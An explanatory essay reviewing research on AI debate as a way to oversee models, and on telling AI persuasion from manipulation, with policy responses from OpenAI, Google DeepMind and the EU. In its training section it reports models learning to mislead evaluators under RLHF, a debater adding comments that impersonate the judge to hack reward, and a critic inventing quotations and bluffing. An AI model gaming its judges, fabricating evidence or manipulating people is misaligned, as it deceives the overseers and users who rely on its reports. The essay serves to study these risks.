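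Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Bob wins if Alice can't answer that, or if she switches to Hawaii, which amounts to admitting defeat. The debate stays short because each side raises only the point it expects to be decisive.

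The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought this should be tested in each setting.

### Reading one report out of sixteen

Suppose a town has 16 laboratory reports on its tap water, and the judge has time to read only one. Alice claims two samples failed, but only sample 3 did. Bob has read the reports. In each round, Alice must divide the reports still in dispute into two halves and state how many failed in each, so that the two numbers add up to her previous count. Bob then picks the half whose count he disputes.

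| Reports in dispute | Failures Alice claims in each half | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 1 in reports 1–8, 1 in reports 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 0 in reports 9–12, 1 in reports 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 in reports 13–14, 0 in reports 15–16 | 13–14 |
| 13 and 14 | 0 in report 13, 1 in report 14 | 14 |

The judge reads report 14, sees that the sample passed, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice's total is false, at least one of her halves must be false too, so Bob always has a false claim to dispute, and he has none if she tells the truth throughout. With a million reports, the debate would take only 20 rounds and the judge would read just one report.

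Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, as an illustration of a theorem. They imagine the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its work doesn't explode as questions get longer. Such a program can solve the problems in a class called P by itself. If an AI supplies a solution for it to check, as one might check a completed sudoku, it can handle the class NP. A debate with one statement from each side goes further. Alice wins if

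∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that Alice can make some statement x that leads the judge H to side with her on question q, whatever reply y Bob makes. With enough rounds and perfect players, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes counting very large collections and perfect play in many board games.

Real debaters and human judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might be unable to change a false belief the judge already held. They also saw a problem with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, since refuting one piece doesn't refute the whole argument. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated their confidence.

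Their one completed experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, was shown only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, which gave the honest program an advantage it would lack in most arguments, where a liar can make up evidence.

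### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Language models eventually became good enough to debate in words. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues gave two models a science fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for one answer over three rounds, before a judge who couldn't read the story. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

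| Correct answers | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write as many as 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to persuade a judge. More persuasive debaters led language model judges to more correct answers, while more persuasive consultants led them to fewer. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer. At least in this setting, rewarding persuasion helped judges find the truth, as long as an equally persuasive opponent argued the other side.

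Two features of the experiment may have helped the correct answer win. Software marked which quotations really came from the story, a check that listeners in the political persuasion experiments didn't have. The models may also have been bad at arguing for answers they believed were wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, on questions with no agreed answer, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If that also holds for factual questions, the correct answer could lose some of its advantage once developers train models to win from either side.

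### When the judge has the same information

The judges in the story experiment may have improved because the debate supplied missing evidence, not because it helped them reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In most of them, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent.

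Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, so the researchers also let the AI choose its answer. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. The judge rejected wrong choices much more often when an opponent was present, but also rejected slightly more right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 0.14 to 0.16 for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

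In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. These problems occurred together and in only two pairs, so it's unclear from this study which mattered more. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single criticism may be enough when the judge can check it.

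### People who start with the wrong belief

Human judges bring their own opinions to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on the topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in a consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

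The rise is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't impressive when guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is about 47% to 67%. Some of the gain may have come from people who were guessing and happened to start below 50%.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges and giving better ones more weight. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

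Results for language model judges were mixed. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also had panels of seven judges discuss each debate, after instructing some judges to start with false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Adding more copies of a judge is therefore a poor safeguard, because they may agree only because they share a mistake.

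### Training a model to win approval

These experiments tested debates between finished models, but the original proposal was to use debate in training. A known danger of training on approval without an opponent is that a model can earn more reward by becoming more convincing without being right more often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's ratings. The researchers compared how accurately people evaluated a model's answers before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody intended the training to reward deception. The models studied are now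 old, but training on people's ratings still creates an incentive to produce answers that seem correct even when they are wrong.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the same danger with a language model supplying the approval. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model called "Alice" to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in Alice's favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure Alice's progress.

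When Alice had no opponent, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, these comments appeared in almost every answer. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, "Bob", who received the share of the votes that Alice didn't get. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain from adding Bob was small, but more importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, so a developer with no answer key wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

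But Bob learned to persuade the judge too. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he earned nothing by agreeing. In early trials without a word limit, he exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer criticisms, and he won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and bluffed. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

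The researchers think that without such restrictions, debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge. They also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The assumption that refuting a lie is easier than lying therefore seems to depend on the debate's rules and how capable the judge is. It is also more likely to hold in mathematics, where the judge can in principle check a step, than in a dispute about a bottle ban.

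### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the example with the laboratory reports, Bob knew which half of each count was false. Suppose instead that he knows the correct total from an official summary but hasn't read the reports. He can only guess which half to dispute, so he has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false report, and Alice will usually win with a false count.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which it credits to work by Barnes in 2020. The problem arises when both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage. The judge can't reject every argument that the opposing debater calls flawed, because that debater could then defeat any long, correct argument the same way.

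The 2018 theorem avoided the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. This result covers questions for which such a protocol exists, but an honest debater may still face an argument it can't efficiently check.

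*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. A "prover" breaks the question into smaller claims, and the critic, called an "estimator", gives each claim a probability. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If a dishonest prover has hidden the flaw so well that even the prover can't tell which claim is false, it won't know which estimate to challenge.

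The guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only to "stable" arguments, roughly those whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability is only 0.37, but if each has 0.999, it is 0.90. This argument is unstable because an estimator could hardly justify one figure over the other. Some questions may have no efficient, stable argument. For these questions, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true answer. These guarantees are theorems about idealised players, and the experiments above used simpler forms of debate.

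### Advocates and artificial judges

Law courts have long relied on opposing advocates, and some people now propose using language models as legal assistants or even judges. A judge should respond to arguments without letting the better advocate win regardless of the merits of the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far models meet this standard. Suttle and Lillis released the first results in April 2026 and later expanded them.

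They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases with the advocates assigned at random. For each pair of advocates, the researchers calculated

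persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25, which is how far the winner exceeded an even split.

Every judge favoured some advocates over others. On average, the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the pair with the largest gap, the figure ranged from 63% to 91%.

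A low persuadability score doesn't always mean that a judge reasons independently. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties, so it probably couldn't tell which argument was stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11%.

How the argument was presented also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its view 11% of the time when it read a single argument against its earlier conclusion, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a user's reply to its decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Hearing two advocates removes much of the pressure to agree, because there is no single user to please.

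### Was it the law or the rhetoric?

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the winning advocates had better legal points or just expressed them better. They gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

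They then had two of the advocates argue against themselves, with only one side seeing the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. The researchers calculated that all eight would favor the same side by chance only 0.4% of the time. That calculation treats the results as independent, but the same two advocates produced all the arguments.

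Judges also tended to be more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones, though the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more American law, so the judges could have been responding to legal content. Together, the tests suggest that substance played some part, but they can't show how large a part.

Human experts don't provide a clear standard either. Two law graduates assessed which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge, and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (kappa = 0.12). The graduates and the models all rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the models ranked GPT-4o last. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether persuasion led to better decisions.

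### What argumentation research could add

In most of these experiments, the judge gives a verdict and perhaps a confidence level. Neither shows whether the winner answered the objections or merely sounded convincing. Argumentation research has tools for telling the two apart, but using them to oversee AI is mainly a proposal.

One is an explicit attack graph. In the holiday debate, Bali attacks Alaska, the passport problem attacks Bali, and the express service attacks the passport problem. Dung's rules accept the express service and Bali and reject Alaska, so Bob wins. The rules can't determine whether the service takes two weeks, but they show the judge that this is the fact to check. They would also make it harder for Alice to win by ignoring Bob's reply and writing more about Alaska.

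However, extracting such a graph from finished text is unreliable. In the legal study, two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 texts and got the same number for only one text. It would probably be easier to have debaters label their own attacks as they go and let their opponents dispute the labels. A graph still wouldn't help with a flaw that nobody can locate, since nobody could add the attack.

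Critical questions could help when a judge accepts a critic's opinion without checking it. Such a judge is relying on an expert without asking Walton's questions about the expert's evidence. A debate protocol could require the judge to state, before giving a verdict, what the critic's evidence is and whether the judge has checked it. This is worth trying because Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the pairs where judges verified claims, though their results don't show that a list of questions would make a careless judge verify them.

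A third possibility is to score how many objections a debater answers separately from how convincing the judge finds the case. Suppose Alice argues for the bottle ban, Bob raises five objections, and she answers three. The judge finds her case 80% convincing. Reporting "80%, with two objections unanswered" would point a human supervisor to those two objections. The supervisor could also notice if a model learned to raise the first number without reducing the second.

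But if this score were used as a training reward, Bob could exploit it by raising dozens of trivial objections, much as the critic in the Gemini experiment learned to quibble over the wording of problems. The judge would have to decide which objections deserved an answer, and Bob would learn to influence that decision too. An experiment could test whether the separate scores are any harder to exploit than the overall verdict by training one group of models on each, then comparing both with the correct answers.

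## Telling persuasion from manipulation, and judging the risk

When a judge picks the wrong side in an AI debate, you can't tell from the verdict alone whether the question was hard or one of the debaters tricked them. Measured persuasion has a similar limit, because it shows that someone's view changed but not whether it changed fairly. Most people wouldn't mind a campaigner winning support for a bottle ban with accurate test results for the tap water, but they would object to an invented safety scare. Unfair influence is usually called manipulation, and researchers disagree about what makes it unfair.

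### Process, outcome and interests

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by how it influences people. It uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

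Deception is one form of manipulation under this definition, but manipulation doesn't require false statements. It can work without the person noticing, or by stirring up guilt or fear that the person is fully aware of but acts on against their better judgment. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that manipulated people, if they notice that anything changed, feel "played" and can't understand their own motives when they look back.

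Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a simpler distinction. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. This leaves open how to classify a chatbot that openly shames people for buying bottled water without deceiving anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues would count shaming as manipulative, but they admit that their own distinction is hard to apply. Their example is a fitness coach who presents good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. It makes more sense to classify each part of such a conversation than to label the whole.

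Another approach, judging influence by its outcome, can mislead. Honest advice can end badly, as when someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A coach who manipulates a client may still leave them healthier. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes are hard to foresee. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person but harm another who is already underweight.

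When a question has a known answer, researchers can at least measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could move belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy theory also rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward. But arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for it. This kind of test wouldn't work for the bottle ban, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the policy.

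A third approach is based on the interests of the person being influenced. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's version, in which beneficial persuasion uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Because these definitions combine process with interests, they don't cover facts that lead someone into a harmful choice or tricks that lead someone into a good one. Applying them also requires deciding what a person's interests are. A donation to Save the Children, for example, leaves the donor poorer but may be exactly what the donor wants to do with the money.

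### Honest persuasion that could still be dangerous

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, describes a kind of influence that would pass most of these tests. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and take a share of the benefit, much as a market maker profits by connecting buyers with sellers.

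Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap assignments so that more of them got the committees they wanted. This gave the senators reason to keep him happy. An AI could do this for far more people and search far more possible deals. Binder therefore sees honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and thinks a sufficiently intelligent one would be well beyond human ability even without deceiving anyone.

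The danger is collective. Each person may gain from their own deal and still prefer that the AI not become so powerful. But anyone who refuses loses the whole benefit and hardly slows the AI down, because everyone else accepts. Someone who judged each conversation by its process, or by the interests of the person in it, would miss this danger. They would have to look at the combined outcome to see it.

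This is an argument about future systems, supported by one historical example. Johnson also harassed senators, so even that example isn't purely honest persuasion. Much of what he did was negotiation in Walton and Krabbe's sense, and a senator who trades a vote for a committee seat may not change their opinion of the bill. The experiments on political persuasion measured changes of opinion, so they provide little evidence about how good AI would be at making deals.

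### Could quality ratings detect manipulation?

Argument researchers have spent years defining what makes an argument bad, so their measures might help detect manipulation. Here are three invented messages in favour of the bottle ban:

- A chatbot tells a resident that everyone on the street supports the ban and will remember who didn't.
- A chatbot makes 20 factual claims in a few minutes, two of them false.
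- Eight towns have tried a ban. Litter fell in three and rose in five, and a chatbot accurately describes the three successes without mentioning the rest.

The table shows which of the 2017 taxonomy's dimensions should flag each message.

| Message | Dimension that should flag it | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from neighbours | Local relevance and local sufficiency | Only the text |
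| Twenty claims, two of them false | Local acceptability | A way to check every claim |
| Three successes out of eight | Global sufficiency | The missing evidence |

The appeal to the neighbours is the easiest to catch. Their disapproval may be a reason to keep quiet, but it isn't a reason to ban bottles by law. El-Sayed and colleagues list pressure to conform among the manipulative strategies with the highest risk of harm. Models can already do part of this detection, since GPT-4.1 scored well above chance on the ArgBench tasks that include naming fallacies. But people often commit fallacies in good faith, so a fallacy detector would also flag many honest arguments.

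The 20 claims are harder to judge, because an acceptable premise only has to be worthy of belief. The raters in the 2017 study could give a text full marks for acceptability without checking its claims. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* suggests teaching models to check arguments against a source of facts when they rate acceptability. That would help a lot, because people can't check much during a conversation. A resident who checked three of the 20 claims at random would have only a 28% chance of finding a false one.

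Even then, if all 20 claims were true and relevant, the message could get high ratings for cogency although nobody would have time to think about them all. A listener can reject reasons they have had a chance to inspect, as Simon requires, but a fast enough chatbot may not give them that chance.

Selective evidence is the case most likely to go undetected. Every statement is true and relevant, and three successes may well seem sufficient to someone who hasn't heard about the failures. The message should fail on global sufficiency, because it doesn't answer an obvious objection, that bans may have failed elsewhere. But few ordinary debate posts answer any objection, so a detector that relied on this dimension would flag most of them too. The attack graph can also miss the omission, because it shows only the arguments that someone has entered.

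El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among their mechanisms, but their definitions don't clearly settle this case. The chatbot gave relevant facts, which fits rational persuasion, but it also misrepresented the evidence as a whole, which fits manipulation. To catch the misrepresentation, someone would have to check what happened in the other five towns. An opponent in a debate would have a reason to check, but a rater who sees only the text would not.

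How much this gap matters may depend on the topic. When Costello and colleagues told a model to provide only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Even carefully chosen true statements apparently worked far less well than false ones. Policy disputes may be different because both sides usually have plenty of true facts to choose from.

### A quality predictor can help a manipulator

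The same measures can be used the other way round. In their 2024 paper on instructing models to rate arguments, Wachsmuth and seven co-authors warned that models that accurately predict how people perceive argument quality "directly raise concerns". Their ethics statement covers factual errors that shift people's beliefs, social biases, the personal data needed to predict what a particular audience will find convincing, and the question of who decides what makes a good argument.

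Deliberate exploitation would take little more than this, although the paper doesn't describe it. A program that predicts how convincing a draft will seem can help a student revise an essay, but it can just as easily help a fraudster choose among 16 versions of a scam. In the *Science* experiments, a similar predictor chose a chatbot's replies. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on those experiments, warns that optimising models for persuasion may make them less truthful.

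A predictor of cogency may be safer, but only if it actually predicts cogency. If it learned from ratings that reflect one general impression of each text, a manipulator could use it much like a predictor of effectiveness.

Manipulation detectors have a related problem. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using transcripts of highly persuasive conversations to train classifiers that recognise harmful techniques, but they note that people have found ways to evade safety classifiers that work from few or no examples. Anyone who can query a detector can keep rewriting a message until it passes. The selective account of the eight towns might pass on the first attempt.

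One sensible precaution is to adapt arguments to an audience only when that suits the system's purpose. Wachsmuth and his co-authors think debating systems could do this, but they advise against it for argument search engines, which should help people form their own opinions.

### Is AI persuading people outside experiments?

One reason for concern is that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments. Another is that it may cost less. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures include the cost of reaching people, so the saving is at most about half, even though a chatbot's messages cost very little to produce.

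*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for matching effects in the real world and found almost none. The most direct evidence comes from the November 2026 US midterm elections, when a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.17 points.

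Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But voters can't ask an advertisement questions, so these results hardly test the kind of persuasion that worked in the experiments. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an AI effect of half a point.

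Tadepalli also cites foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. This shows AI text doesn't automatically find an audience. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be better hidden.

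Linch reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, estimating that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but thinks that experiments may also underestimate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try.

Linch's estimate doesn't contradict the victory over the debaters as much as it seems to, because Linch uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include getting people's attention, building relationships and shaping what they want, as well as changing their minds in a typed conversation. An AI could be the best in the world at changing minds in a typed conversation and mediocre at the rest. Tadepalli's evidence is also consistent with this. It makes a large effect from AI campaigning in 2026 unlikely, but it can't rule out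 a small one.

### Attention, reach and detection

Attention is probably the main reason for the gap. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people who are doing something else. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, an even lower rate than the response to the campaign texts. Tadepalli adds that people who agree to join an experiment may not hold their views very strongly.

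This obstacle mostly affects persuaders who have to find an audience. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to support the bottle ban is already paying attention. Huxiu points out that if AI becomes the usual way to search, shop and get political information, even a small effect per conversation could give the company behind it great power. Tadepalli's essay deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform. The fact that people ignore campaign text messages is therefore not much reassurance about assistants they consult every day, because the company that runs such an assistant, or anyone who secretly altered it, would already have the reach that campaigns lack.

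Recognising that they are talking to an AI could also make people either less or more likely to be persuaded. A voter who recognises a chatbot may delete its message, which would help explain the low response rates. But Tomaino found that people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. An AI label could therefore reduce the number of people who take part in a conversation while making it more persuasive for those who do.

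Knowing how AI works may protect people better than knowing that AI is present. The researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that users more familiar with AI models were less susceptible to persuasion by them, possibly because they knew the models make mistakes. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models which start spreading lies will lose the trust that makes them persuasive. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude over ten questions provide some support for this. But people have to discover the lies first, and the participants who heard Costello and colleagues' model promote a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards.

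Researchers can study the public posts of a fake social media account, but they usually can't see people's private conversations with an assistant. If assistants were gradually shifting people's opinions, election results and reports on influence campaigns would be poor places to look for it.

### What developers and the EU measure

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a dangerous capability before releasing a model. In April 2025, the company removed it from the Preparedness Framework, its policy for preparing for severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement which of these conditions persuasion failed to meet, but a gradual change in public opinion would be hard to classify as instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

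OpenAI now deals with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, by investigating misuse, and through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that this meant watching for violations after a model's release. The company explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the change because he had considered including persuasion one of the best things about the earlier version.

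This approach relies mainly on counting detected misuse, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. It could also miss a model that misleads users without being told to. The Model Spec is meant to cover that case, but OpenAI describes it as a target, not a claim about how its models already behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged a later version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Preparedness Framework may change more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, though on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

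In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if its manipulative abilities let it systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so that severe harm could reasonably be expected. Google calls this level exploratory. It doesn't recommend the most costly security measures for such models, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

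Google's evidence comes closer to measuring persuasion. King describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly told to manipulate them, an AI without those instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They measured changes in attitudes and behaviour, such as choices in a simulated investment task, and separately counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts. The AI was least effective on health topics, and its success in one area didn't predict success in another, which suggests that a single manipulation score for a model would mean little.

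Using both measures is better than either alone, since a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or persuade them with ordinary facts. But even together they don't show which tactic caused a change, and King says this needs more research. Counting tactics could also miss selective evidence, unless the person or program reading the transcript knows what the AI left out.

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, and the final version, which took effect in February 2025, keeps its main conditions. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause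 significant harm.

The ban therefore depends on both process and outcome, which makes it narrow. It would not cover Binder's honest deals, and it probably would not cover a flood of true claims. The false story about bottled water is deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that voting for a bottle ban is a significant harm. Proving that a person would otherwise have decided differently is also difficult. Experiments can show this for a group of people by comparing them with a control group, but no such comparison is possible for one person's decision.

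The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI and Google have signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. The code calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't prescribe a specific test for manipulation. Developers could run controlled experiments like Google's, or they could have a language model rate how persuasive transcripts seem. The second method would be much cheaper but wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.
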